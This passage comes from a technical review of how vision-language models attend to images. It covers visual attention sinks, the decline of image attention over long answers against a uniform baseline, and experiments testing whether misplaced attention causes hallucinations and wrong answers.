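In Gemma-4, the evidence that the model uses its sinks comes instead from which layers they appear in. Most of its layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the image's roughly 1,080 tokens sit between the system prompt and the question. In these windowed layers, the question therefore cannot reach the text sink near the start of the sequence, and the visual sinks appear in these same layers. In the seven or eight layers with full attention, no visual token receives a large share of attention.

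Zhang and colleagues tested whether the window causes the sinks by shrinking the image to 261 tokens, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. In the windowed layers of Gemma-4-12B, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 60% to 14%, while the share going to the text before the image rose from zero to 49%. The most-attended visual token dropped from 10% of all attention to 3%. The two smaller models changed in the same way. This supports the idea that visual tokens absorb attention that would otherwise go to the text. They aren't an exact substitute for the text sink, though, because the freed attention spread over the text before the image, with little going to the sink. The smaller image was also coarser, so the test changed both the image's detail and whether the prompt fitted inside the window.

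Gemma-4's sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, so they also contribute much more to a head's output than the other models' sinks do. Removing that contribution changed the output's direction substantially, with a cosine between the old and new output of 0.67 in Gemma-4-12B, 0.41 in E4B and 0.02 in E2B.

The key edit does not settle whether Gemma-4's answers depend on this contribution, because it largely failed to remove the sinks. In Gemma-4-12B, the most-attended visual token still held 13% of the image attention, down from 15%. The edit did change the output more than in other models, with a KL divergence of 0.53 on V* for Gemma-4-12B, whose accuracy went from 68% to 65%. Gemma-4's heads do pass on what the sinks hold, so results from Qwen3-VL do not justify deleting these tokens in Gemma-4. Zhang and colleagues leave open what the sinks' values contain, which could be a description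 of the image or a constant that the later layers rely on.

### Which disagreements remain

Several of the conflicting results come from testing different things. Luo and colleagues showed that encoder sinks can be enough to answer some questions, and Fan and colleagues showed that the model can do without them. Both findings can be true if the other patches contain the same information. DIYSink's gains come from retraining, whereas the masking, deletion and key-editing tests use models with fixed weights. Gemma-4 differs from the other models because of the window and the length of the sinks' value vectors.

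Studies disagree about how much attention encoder sinks receive, even in the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Luo and colleagues found that a sink receives about seven times as much attention as an ordinary token, and Choi and colleagues also found that sinks receive far more. Fan and colleagues, however, report that the decoder gives sinks little attention. The studies may disagree partly because they define sinks differently. Fan and colleagues selected tokens by their norm at the encoder's last layer, but LLaVA takes its visual tokens from the second-to-last layer, and Luo and colleagues found weaker signs of sinks in last-layer features. Measuring attention to the tokens selected under each definition, on the same images, would show whether this explains the disagreement.

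The tests also leave open whether models need their sinks to answer questions about whole scenes. Zhang and colleagues measured answers on V* and HR-Bench, where the evidence is a small detail. Luo and colleagues would expect a model without its sinks to lose little on such questions, and perhaps to gain. Fan and colleagues' deletion test included general benchmarks only for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and an average over many questions could hide a loss on the few about whole scenes. Applying the key edit to Qwen3-VL-8B on whole-scene questions, with encoder and decoder sinks counted separately, would test the two views where their predictions differ.

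## How attention to the image changes as an answer grows longer

Visual sinks receive their share of attention from the first word of an answer, but drift develops over time, so detecting it requires measuring attention at many points in the same answer. Most published measurements track the decline in attention to the image, which looks large, often half or more by the end of the answer. Part of every such decline occurs because each word the model writes adds a token that also receives attention, leaving less for the image.

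### Plotting the two curves

The researcher lets the model write its answer and saves the attention weights at every step. For step $t$, the image attention share averaged over $L$ layers and $H$ heads is

$$S_t = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{j \in I}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,j}$$

A row of attention weights is easy to assign to the wrong word because the decoder predicts each word from the position before it. If the answer begins "A cup", the attention that produced "cup" is in the row for "A".

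Answers differ in length, so the curves need a common horizontal axis. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, use the token's absolute position and stop each curve where fewer than 20% of the answers have not yet ended. The right end covers only the long answers, which may be responses to harder questions. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, divide every answer into 20 equal parts. Each answer contributes to the whole curve, but the last part combines token 30 of a short answer with token 500 of a long one. A safer plot uses absolute positions and includes only answers that reach, say, 300 tokens.

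Detecting spatial drift requires a second curve, $r_B$, the share of image attention that falls on the target region, measured at the same steps as $S_t$. The model shows decay if $S_t$ falls while $r_B$ stays level, and spatial drift if $r_B$ falls while $S_t$ stays level. The target box must also match the object being named at each step. In "The knife is next to a cup", using the cup's box throughout would count attention on the knife as an error even while the model writes "knife". Comparing an early and a late mention of the same object avoids this.

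Curves of this second kind are rare. The nearest equivalent comes from models that generate text and images in one sequence. *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?* (2026) tracks the share of attention to all earlier images that goes to one known to be relevant. Irrelevant images still received attention, and attention spread more widely as the context grew.

### What uniform attention would look like

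Suppose a model gives every token the same weight. With $N$ visual tokens, $T$ text tokens in the prompt and $t$ generated tokens, the image attention share is

$$U_t = \frac{N}{N + T + t}$$

With 576 visual tokens and 100 prompt tokens, the image's share of attention starts at 85% and falls to 34% after 1,000 generated tokens. The table gives this share, in percent, for three image sizes with the same 100 prompt tokens.

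| Generated tokens | 32 visual tokens | 576 visual tokens | 2,304 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 85 | 96 |
| 100 | 14 | 74 | 92 |
| 300 | 7 | 59 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 34 | 68 |

If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the share going to 576 visual tokens would fall by 60%, from about 85% to 34%, as the answer grew by 1,000 tokens. A falling share is therefore evidence of neglect of the image only if it falls faster than this baseline. A measured share that drops from 17% to 6.9% is a fifth of the baseline at both ends, whereas one that drops from 17% to 3.4% goes from a fifth of the baseline to a tenth.

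The uniform baseline is still crude, because a text token usually receives far more attention than a visual token. Suppose the softmax numerators add up to 15 for the image and 85 for the prompt's text, so the image gets 15% of the attention. If each new token has the same numerator as an average visual token, 1,000 new tokens add 26 and the image's share falls to 11.9%. If each has ten times that numerator, they add 260 and the share falls to 4.2%. In both cases the share falls even though the model's scores for the image tokens stay the same.

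A better control leaves out the generated tokens and measures the fraction of the attention on the prompt that goes to the image. For one head and a fixed query, new tokens shrink the weights on the image and on the prompt's text by the same factor, which cancels in this fraction. If the image goes from 20% to 10% of all attention while the prompt's text goes from 40% to 20%, the image gets a third of the attention on the prompt both times. If the text instead stays at 40%, the image's fraction drops to a fifth, which the growing answer cannot explain. The factor also cancels in $r_B$, so the curve for spatial drift needs no correction for length.

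A fall in attention to the image can matter even when it matches the baseline. Whatever the cause, the head multiplies the image's values by smaller weights, so less information from the image reaches the new word. Comparing the fall with the baseline only shows whether the model's queries have shifted away from the image.

The growing number of text tokens does not by itself explain every attention curve. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) reports that the ratio of text attention to visual attention rises and then levels off at nearly 100. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, an answer would need about 57,000 text tokens to reach that ratio against 576 visual tokens, and the ratio would keep rising as the answer grew.

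### Photograph descriptions from eight models

Yang, Cui and colleagues asked eight models to describe 500 COCO photographs in detail, in up to 512 tokens. From the first twentieth of the description to the last, the image attention share fell by 53% to 80% in seven models and by 26% in InstructBLIP. In each model, 91% to 99.5% of the heads attended less to the image in the last fifth of the answer than in the first fifth, so the decline does not come from a few unusual heads.

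The two extremes show why measured falls in image attention should be compared with a uniform-attention baseline. LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions averaged 214 words, or roughly 280 tokens. Even if it had only the 729 visual tokens of a single image crop, uniform attention to the image would fall by less than 30%, but the measured fall was 80%. InstructBLIP has 32 visual tokens, so uniform attention would fall by around 70% over a description of its usual length. The measured fall was much smaller, at 26%.

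They also used CHAIR to label each object in the descriptions as present or hallucinated, and measured the image attention share when the model wrote it. The table gives the shares in percent. "Late" means the second half of the description.

| Model | All words, early | All words, late | Objects in the picture | Hallucinated objects | Hallucinated objects that came late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
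| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 11.6 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 9.1 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 12.7 | 7.6 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 13.2 | 8.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| InternVL3 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 56.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 59.1 | 53.3 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 72.7 |
| Average | 17.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 58.0 |

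The share of LLaVA-1.5's attention that went to the image fell by 41%, from 11.1% to 6.5%, over descriptions of about 110 tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the added text would lower that share by about 15%. The growing text therefore accounts for the whole drop only if each new text token draws much more attention than an image patch does.

Hallucinated objects drew less image attention than real ones in every model, which fits the idea that attention decay causes errors. But they also appeared later, by 4.8 to 21.8% of the description's length, and attention falls with position. The average share of attention on the image fell by 4.1 percentage points from early to late in the description. If "early" means the first half and the fall is steady, the delay alone would produce a gap of 0.4 to 1.8 points, compared with the observed gap of 2.2. Position may therefore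 explain most of the gap or only a small part. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same position would separate the effect of position from any link between low attention and hallucination.

Two other results in the table suggest that declining attention to the image does not fully explain hallucination. In LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, fewer than half of the hallucinated objects appeared in the second half of the answer. All eight models also attended more to the image when writing a hallucinated object than when writing the average late word, so models can write false objects while still attending to the image. They may be attending to the wrong part of it, which the image attention share does not measure.

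Yang and colleagues use these measurements to motivate a decoding method. At each step, the method copies the stored text and averages neighbouring tokens in the copy, grouping them around the tokens that attended least to the image. It leaves the visual tokens unchanged. It then adds the predictions from this copy to the ordinary ones, which lowered the average share of hallucinated objects from 10.1% to 8.0%. Using the copy blurs the text as well as increasing attention to the image, so this result does not isolate the effect of attention.

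### An early peak, and removing the image after it

In reasoning answers, attention to the image follows a different pattern, rising briefly before it declines. Sammani and Deligiannis measured this in eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 families on four benchmarks. WeMath (mathematics) and LogicVista (visual logic) consist mainly of reasoning problems, MMStar mixes perception with reasoning, and HallusionBench tests hallucination. In all eight models, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the image's share could only fall as the answer grew, so the initial rise reflects a change in what the models attend to. The largest total weight that any single head gave the image also declined, and the image received most of its attention in the middle layers. *On Test-Time Scaling for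 Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same early peak and fall on WeMath.

Sammani and Deligiannis then deleted all the visual tokens from the decoder's memory at a chosen step and let the model finish its answer. The question and the words already written stayed in memory, along with whatever they had absorbed from the image. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the average fraction of the prompt that the deletion removed at step 300, counting zero for answers that had already ended or that became longer than the original.

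| Benchmark and model | Image kept | Deleted at step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Prompt removed at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 0.1 |
| MMStar, Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 3.9 |
| WeMath, Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 6.9 |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 9.6 |
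| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 | 28.2 |

The paper concludes that models depend on the visual tokens mainly at the start, and that deleting them at about step 200 does little harm. The strongest evidence comes from HallusionBench, where deleting them at step 50 removed 53.5% of the prompt on average without lowering accuracy. So for these yes-or-no questions, the model had already extracted the information it needed from the image by then.

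The late deletions are weaker evidence because the prompts asked for a brief explanation. Qwen3-VL-4B's answers on HallusionBench averaged only 109 tokens, and almost none were still running by step 300, so a score equal to the original is little evidence of whether a long answer needs the image. The most informative late result comes from Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, where many answers were still running. Its score fell 4.0 points over all questions, and the drop was larger among unfinished answers, since finished ones could not change. Some long reasoning therefore still uses the image after 300 tokens.

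*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) ran an earlier version of the test on a much larger model, QVQ-72B-Preview, removing the image at eight stages of its reasoning. The paper calls the decline "visual forgetting", but the attention curve alone does not establish that the model forgets the image. A model that has already copied the numbers from a diagram into its text may have little need to attend to the diagram again.

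### Hallucination against reasoning length

Liu and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes hallucination worse by comparing reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, using five perception benchmarks. The reasoning models hallucinated more at both sizes, 3B and 7B. Because the reasoning models differ from the originals in training as well as answer length, they also varied the length within one model. One of their three methods took the average difference between the hidden states of long and short answers and added a multiple of it to every layer. The gray-wall example came from a model whose answers were lengthened this way.

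Accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning lengthened. It usually peaked with short or moderate reasoning on perception questions and with longer reasoning on mathematics questions. Accuracy was lower with empty reasoning than with normal reasoning for both types of question.

Their measure RH-AUC summarises the balance in one number. At each length, $R$ is accuracy on reasoning questions and $H$ is accuracy on perception questions, where a high $H$ means few hallucinations. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the lengths by $R$, and compute the area under the curve:

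$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{R_{i+1} - R_i}{2}\,(H_{i+1} + H_i)$$

Three lengths with $(R, H)$ of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) give an area under the curve of 0.70, because perception is still 0.8 when reasoning reaches 0.6. A straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives 0.5. A model whose two scores rise together from (0, 0) to (1, 1) also gets 0.5, so the curve is needed to tell these two cases apart.

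Nine reasoning models scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on RH-Bench, Liu and colleagues' set of 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions. Ocean-R1-7B scored highest and also wrote the shortest answers to the reasoning questions, averaging 262 tokens, while the others averaged 392 to 473.

Liu and colleagues' attention evidence consists of heat maps without numbers or a length baseline. In the lengthened answers, attention moved to the instruction. Because the instruction is part of the prompt, it would have lost attention along with the image if the growing answer were the only cause. Liu and colleagues call their conclusions observational, and all their models share the Qwen2.5-VL base.

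Researchers can also look for declining attention to the image in the text a model generates, without using attention weights. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, divided the reasoning of several models into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered what it had seen ("Let me double-check the image") and where it reconsidered its argument. Reconsideration of the argument peaked midway, while reconsideration of the image declined throughout. Step-by-step reasoning raised average scores by 6.1% on mathematics and 4.9% on questions about several images, but lowered them by 4.6% on locating objects and 4.8% on counting. The losses are on tasks that depend on perception, as expected if attention to the image decays, though Jin and colleagues also suggest that the extra steps may be unnecessary or distracting in these tasks.

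### Copying a chart, where the image matters to the end

Declining attention to the image may be harmless when a model reads a diagram once and then calculates, but copying the points of a scatter plot into a list of coordinates requires the model to get each new point from the image. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026) tested five models on this task, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured precision, the share of written points that lie close to a real marker.

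On synthetic charts with every marker recorded, precision was 4.9 to 9.5 percentage points lower in the last quarter of the output than in the first. The models list markers from left to right, so the drop might occur because the right side of the chart is harder to read. To test this, Goel, Das and Takahashi mirrored the charts, which moved markers from the end of the list to the beginning. In charts with a single series, every model was 5.8 to 23.9 points less precise on the same markers when it listed them late than when it listed them early.

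They recorded attention in one of the five models, a version of Gemma 4 31B that they had fine-tuned on charts. They used only its ten layers with full attention, which is sensible because a long output can push the image out of reach of the windowed layers. The image attention share fell in all 50 of the real charts they tested, and the image's share of the attention on the prompt fell in 38. The growing text therefore accounts for part of the decline, but in most charts the model also shifted attention from the image to the prompt's text.

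However, correct and incorrect points at the same position in the output had almost the same image attention, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points (p = 0.50). The photograph descriptions lack this matched comparison. Goel, Das and Takahashi also had the model continue from 20 to 200 prewritten correct points. The amount of history made no significant difference to precision on the next 50 points (p = 0.71). Correct prewritten text competes for attention just as the model's own text does, so this result is evidence against a longer context being the sole cause of late errors. It suggests that something that builds up in the model's own output, such as earlier mistakes, contributes.

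Some outputs also collapsed, meaning that the model stopped tracking the markers and wrote an invented grid or a copy of an earlier series. In synthetic charts, the share of attention on the image was 5.8 percentage points lower during collapsed stretches than just before them, and the share on generated text was 7.3 points higher. A model that copies its earlier output has to attend to that output, so the shift could be part of the collapse rather than its cause.

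How much the fall in image attention matters therefore depends on the task, and other comparisons support this. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) compared multiple-choice questions, short answers and captions for the same images, and found captions especially sensitive to removing the visual tokens at an early layer. It attributes this to the model using the image repeatedly as it writes. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), image attention fell to negligible levels during reasoning, and showing the model the image again at intervals improved on ordinary reasoning by about 1.5%. The gain suggests that seeing the image again helps, but it is too small to support the paper's claim that forgetting the image is the fundamental cause of the models' failures.

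### Drift between layers

Attention can also move between layers while the model produces a single word. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* uses "drift" in this sense, so its results say nothing about the length of an answer. For each layer $i$, the method averages attention over heads, takes the in-image share $r^{(i)}_j$ of every visual token $j$, and computes the KL divergence from the layer before:

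$$K_i = \sum_{j \in I} r^{(i)}_j \left(\log r^{(i)}_j - \log r^{(i-1)}_j\right)$$

If the share of attention on one patch rises from 10% to 90% while the share on another falls from 90% to 10%, $K_i$ is 1.76 with natural logarithms. It is the same whether attention moves from a sink to the knife or from the knife to a sink, so a large $K_i$ means that attention moved, not necessarily that the move was a mistake.

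On 5,000 COCO images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention shifted more between layers for hallucinated objects than for real ones, mainly around layers 8 to 16. The detector finds the largest shift between layers, takes the attention map from just before it, and covers the most-attended 30% of the image in gray. It then measures how much the word's probability drops. A small drop suggests that the word did not depend on the covered area. A small trained network uses all the $K_i$ values (31 for LLaVA-1.5-7B), the word's probabilities before and after covering, and their difference to estimate whether the object is hallucinated.

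For objects in COCO captions, the detector's AUC was 87.4% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, 82.6% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 87.1% with InternVL-2.5-4B. The best of six other methods reached 81.8%, 74.2% and 82.5%. On POPE, the advantage mostly disappeared. A score based only on the model's uncertainty about its next word reached 81.1%, 80.8% and 83.2%, against the detector's 81.4%, 82.5% and 81.1%. The detector also receives the word's probability, so it is unclear from these results how much of its performance comes from movement between layers.

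## How to test whether misplaced attention causes a wrong answer

Wrong answers and weak attention on the evidence often occur together, but something else may cause both. For example, a tiny, blurred cup in a photograph may attract little attention and also be hard to recognise, so more attention might not help. To test whether attention is at fault, a researcher has to change the attention, or the visual information available to it, and see whether the answer changes.

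Hiding part of the image is the weakest test of whether misplaced attention caused a wrong answer, because it shows only that the answer depended on that part. Replacing the learned attention weights shows whether the model needs them. Forcing attention onto the target directly changes the suspected cause. If forcing fails, supplying the evidence in another form helps explain why, because it shows whether the model can answer once the evidence reaches it.

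All four need a control, because almost any disturbance changes some answers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and an edit flips 5% of its answers at random. Five of the 100 wrong answers become right, but 45 of the right answers become wrong. A researcher who checks only the wrong answers would mistake the five flips for a repair. It is safer to count flips in both directions and to compare the edit with one of the same size applied to a random region.

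### Right and wrong answers compared

Xi and colleagues found a threefold difference between right and wrong answers on POPE. Its photographs come from COCO, so they have boxes around the objects. For each decoder layer, Xi and colleagues averaged the attention over heads and drew a link between two visual tokens wherever one gave the other at least 0.1 of its attention. The key region $K$ is the set of patches that overlap the box of the object named in the question. If $E$ is the set of links, the key region's share of them is

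$$\rho = \frac{|\{(j \to i) \in E : i \in K \text{ or } j \in K\}|}{|E|}$$

The average was 13.1% over 100 randomly chosen correct answers and 4.2% over 100 wrong ones. Xi and colleagues conclude that the decoder misallocates its visual attention.

Object size could produce the same gap, because the measure doesn't correct for it. If links joined random pairs of patches, a region covering a fraction $f$ of the image would touch $1 - (1-f)^2$ of the links. An object covering 2.1% of the image would then touch 4.2% of the links, and one covering 6.8% would touch 13.1%. Small objects are harder to recognise, so the wrong answers may involve smaller objects. POPE also includes questions about absent objects, which have no box and therefore no key region, and Xi and colleagues don't explain how they treated these questions. Finally, a sink that many patches attend to adds links to the denominator,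 which lowers the ratio even if attention to the object stays the same.

The links also run only from patch to patch, so they don't measure attention from the question's words to the image, which is the subject of most work on misplaced attention.

Other comparisons find almost no difference in attention between right and wrong answers. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* measured the attention map's number of clusters and spatial entropy in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, and found correlations with correctness of 0.001 and −0.012. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* gives a correlation of about 0.001 for the same three models, so the two papers may describe the same experiments. Cluster count and spatial entropy only measure how compact the attention is, and compact attention can be focused on the wrong object.

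Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs and used CHAIR to separate real objects from hallucinated ones. In layers 20 to 27, where object words attend most to the image, the words for real and hallucinated objects attended to it about equally. This seems to contradict Yang, Cui and colleagues, who found less attention on the image for hallucinated objects. But they averaged over all layers and did not match the objects by position in the description.

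### Hiding the region

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the attended patches caused the hallucinations. For each hallucinated object, they found the patches that received the most attention in layers 20 to 27, masked them in the photograph and generated the description again. In some cases the object disappeared from the description. They attribute these hallucinations to unclear visual evidence, such as a round, ceramic-like area that the model described as a bowl. In other cases the object stayed in the description and attention moved to different patches. They attribute these to the model's associations between things that often occur together, as when it mentions a microwave in a kitchen that has none. The first kind was about twice as common as the second.

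In the bowl case, the model attended to something that wasn't a bowl, and the error went away when that area was hidden. This doesn't show that attention was misplaced, because the most bowl-like patch in the picture is the right place to check for a bowl. The model may have failed to recognise what was there, in which case moving its attention elsewhere would avoid the mistake without correcting it. In the microwave case, attention seems to have little to do with the choice of word.

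A new description can also lose a word because an earlier sentence changed. Masking the same number of random patches would show how often this happens, and the 2 to 1 ratio is hard to interpret without that figure.

To test a wrong answer, the researcher covers the target instead. If the answer stays the same, the evidence probably had no effect on it. This could be because the model didn't attend to the target or because the target's visual tokens held nothing useful, and the test can't distinguish the two. Covering the pixels removes the evidence from both the encoder and the decoder. Blocking only the decoder's attention to the target's tokens may leave some evidence available, because the encoder can mix the target's content into other patches' tokens.

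The choice of benchmark matters too, because if a model can answer most of the questions with much of the image removed, its score will hardly depend on where it attends. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens lowered scores only very slightly on a widely used hallucination benchmark.

### Replacing the learned attention

Xi and colleagues also replaced some of the decoder's attention scores with scores that do not depend on the question. They tried three substitutes, which they computed once per input and reused across the chosen layers and heads. One was the attention map from the last layer of the image encoder. Another was a measure of how much detail each patch contains,

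$$c(p) = \operatorname{grad}(p) + \operatorname{var}(p)$$

where $\operatorname{grad}(p)$ is the average difference in gray level between neighbouring pixels and $\operatorname{var}(p)$ is the variance of the gray levels. A patch of bare tabletop scores low, and one with the edge of the knife scores high. The third substitute was Gaussian noise.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.54 on POPE with its own attention, 87.62 with encoder maps, 87.73 with patch detail and 87.51 with noise. On six other benchmarks, the largest gain from noise was 1.2 points, on HallusionBench, and the only loss was 0.4 points, or four questions, on MathVista.

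These results depend on which heads and layers Xi and colleagues changed. They ranked the heads by how much the last token attended to text, and got the best results by changing heads in the middle of the ranking. They also tried replacing every head. The table gives the results with noise. VMC-Bench combines questions from 20 other tests in multiple-choice form.

| Model | Layers changed | Heads changed (%) | POPE, original | POPE, noise | VMC-Bench, original | VMC-Bench, noise | VMC-Bench, noise in every head |
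|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1–27 | 30 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18–23 | 60 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21–27 | 30 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 66.8 | 67.8 | 30.1 |

With noise in every head, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost about three points and LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost more than half its score. The models were also sensitive to noise in early layers. On VMC-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 48.7 to 36.3 with noise in layers 2 to 7, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B dropped from 66.8 to 52.1 with noise in layers 0 to 6. Reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL were even more sensitive. MM-Eureka-32B scored 72.7% with noise in the 30% of heads that attend most to text, but 16.1% with noise in all heads. The experiments therefore show that the models can work without the learned attention scores of some heads in some layers, but not that they can work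 without attention. Xi and colleagues also used VMC-Bench to choose the heads and layers, so the small gains on that benchmark are probably inflated.

Xi and colleagues do not specify which entries of the attention matrix they replaced. The encoder's maps contain only scores between patches, so they fit the entries where visual tokens attend to other visual tokens. If the other two substitutes replaced only those same entries, the question's words kept their learned attention to the image in every head. The results would then show that the decoder has little need to mix information between patches, which is plausible because the encoder has already done so. They would not show that the decoder can do without attention from the question to the image.

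Under this reading, the replacement test weakens the case that the gap between 13.1% and 4.2% reflects a cause of errors, because both the test and the gap concern attention between patches. If links to the key region produced the correct answers, replacing them with noise should have lowered accuracy, at least if the affected heads and layers carried those links.

Even if the noise reached the question's rows, it may have missed most of the heads that matter for locating objects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the noise left 70% of the heads in each layer unchanged. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two best localisation heads that Kang and colleagues found are in layer 14, but the noise started at layer 18. A decisive test would replace only the scores from the question and answer tokens to the image, in the localisation heads, on questions with a small target.

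### Forcing attention onto the target

Zhang and colleagues' key edit had sent the sinks' attention back to the text sink, so they also tried keeping it on the image by changing the question's attention directly. While the model processed the prompt, they took the attention on the sink tokens at every layer and spread it over the other visual tokens in proportion to the attention each already had. They did this in all heads, and then only in heads with more than half their attention on the image.

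Attention on the target rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and by two to three times in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models, with both versions of the edit. Between 3% and 11% of the answers changed, so the edit affected the output, but new errors offset any corrections. The results are evidence against the idea that sinks cause errors by taking attention away from the target.

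Moving attention from sinks to the other image tokens is a weaker test of whether the model attended to the wrong object, because it raises the target and its competitors by the same factor. In Qwen3-VL-8B's peak layer, for example, sinks hold 66% of the attention on the image and the remaining tokens share 34%. Giving those tokens all of the sinks' attention, in proportion to what they already have, multiplies each one's share by about 2.9. A target with 1% of the image attention rises to 2.9%, but the other non-sink patches rise from 33% to 97%, so they still get 33 times as much attention as the target.

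Raising attention only inside the target box avoids this problem. When Fan and colleagues did this in *Tinted Frames*, accuracy rose by less than three points, so misplaced attention seems to cause some errors, but only a small share of them. On V*, raising attention to the whole image helped nearly as much, so the exact location mattered little there.

### Supplying the evidence another way

A model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Seeing but Not Believing*, using VisualCoT, a dataset in which people marked the evidence for each question. At each layer, they compared the attention to evidence patches with the attention to other patches, separately for right and wrong answers. In models from several families, the deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to other patches even when the answer was wrong. In one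 example, the model answered a question about a Logitech product with "nano receiver", which Liu and colleagues suspect happened because the two terms often appear together in its training text. In other examples, the model refused to answer although the evidence was visible, or gave only part of the answer.

It is less clear how often models attend to the evidence and still answer wrong. Liu and colleagues plot average attention for wrong answers but do not count how many of those answers had attention on the evidence. A minority of errors with very strong attention on the evidence could raise the average for all errors. Across right and wrong answers together, a random evidence patch received more attention in the best layers than a random other patch 79% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

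They then tested whether emphasising the evidence would repair the answers. Using 100 questions from TextVQA, they selected the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked evidence. For each new question, they averaged the attention in those layers and replaced any patch that scored more than ten times as high as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average, which should also remove isolated sinks. They smoothed the resulting map $\tilde{e}$ and used it to darken the rest of the picture:

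$$\hat{\mathcal{I}} = \left(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{e}\right)\mathcal{I}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

A pixel keeps its full brightness where $\tilde{e}$ is 1 and half its brightness where $\tilde{e}$ is 0. The model then answered the question from the altered picture.

Highlighting raised exact-match accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 5.67 percentage points, on four tests of reading text in photographs and documents. The gain was 3.6 points for InternVL3.5-14B (79.3% to 82.9%) and 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B (38.5% to 49.6%). Highlighting adds no pixels, so where it corrected an answer, the evidence was probably already legible at the original resolution.

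But the gains may have other explanations. The prompt for the highlighted pictures also told the model to use only words from the picture, which favours exact matches. Separately telling the model to focus on the relevant evidence changed scores by only −0.6 to +0.8 points, but that instruction did not include the restriction. The LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models ran out of memory when Liu and colleagues extracted their attention, so the highlights for these models came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains in these models show that a good highlight helps, but not that the models' own attention had found the evidence. Highlighting may also improve the visual tokens instead of helping the decoder use the tokens it already had, because the encoder processes the darkened picture from the start.

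Liu and colleagues also tested a method in which the model first describes the relevant details of the image, then answers with that description in its prompt. This raised exact matches by 2.4 to 7.0 points. The description can contain the model's own perceptual errors, so a stricter test would use a correct transcription written by a person. If the model still answers incorrectly with that transcription in its prompt, changing its visual attention is unlikely to help.

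### Lost resolution, weak features and language habits

Three other causes of visual errors can look like misplaced attention. In each case, forcing attention onto the target would not correct the answer, whether the model was attending to the right patches or the wrong ones.

The first is lost resolution. If the software shrinks a photograph until the text on a sign is a smear, the visual tokens cannot contain the text. Zhang and colleagues inserted a crop of the most-attended region from the original photograph while the model was reasoning. All three sizes of Qwen3-VL improved significantly on HR-Bench's 8K images, of which the model had first received only about a third of the pixels. None improved significantly on V*, whose images already fitted in full. This suggests that much of the benefit of cropping comes from extra detail rather than redirected attention. A cleaner test would compare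 two crops of the target, one from the original photograph and one from the reduced copy, enlarged to the same size. If only the crop from the original corrects the answer, resolution was the problem. If both do, the detail was available and the model had failed to find it or use it.

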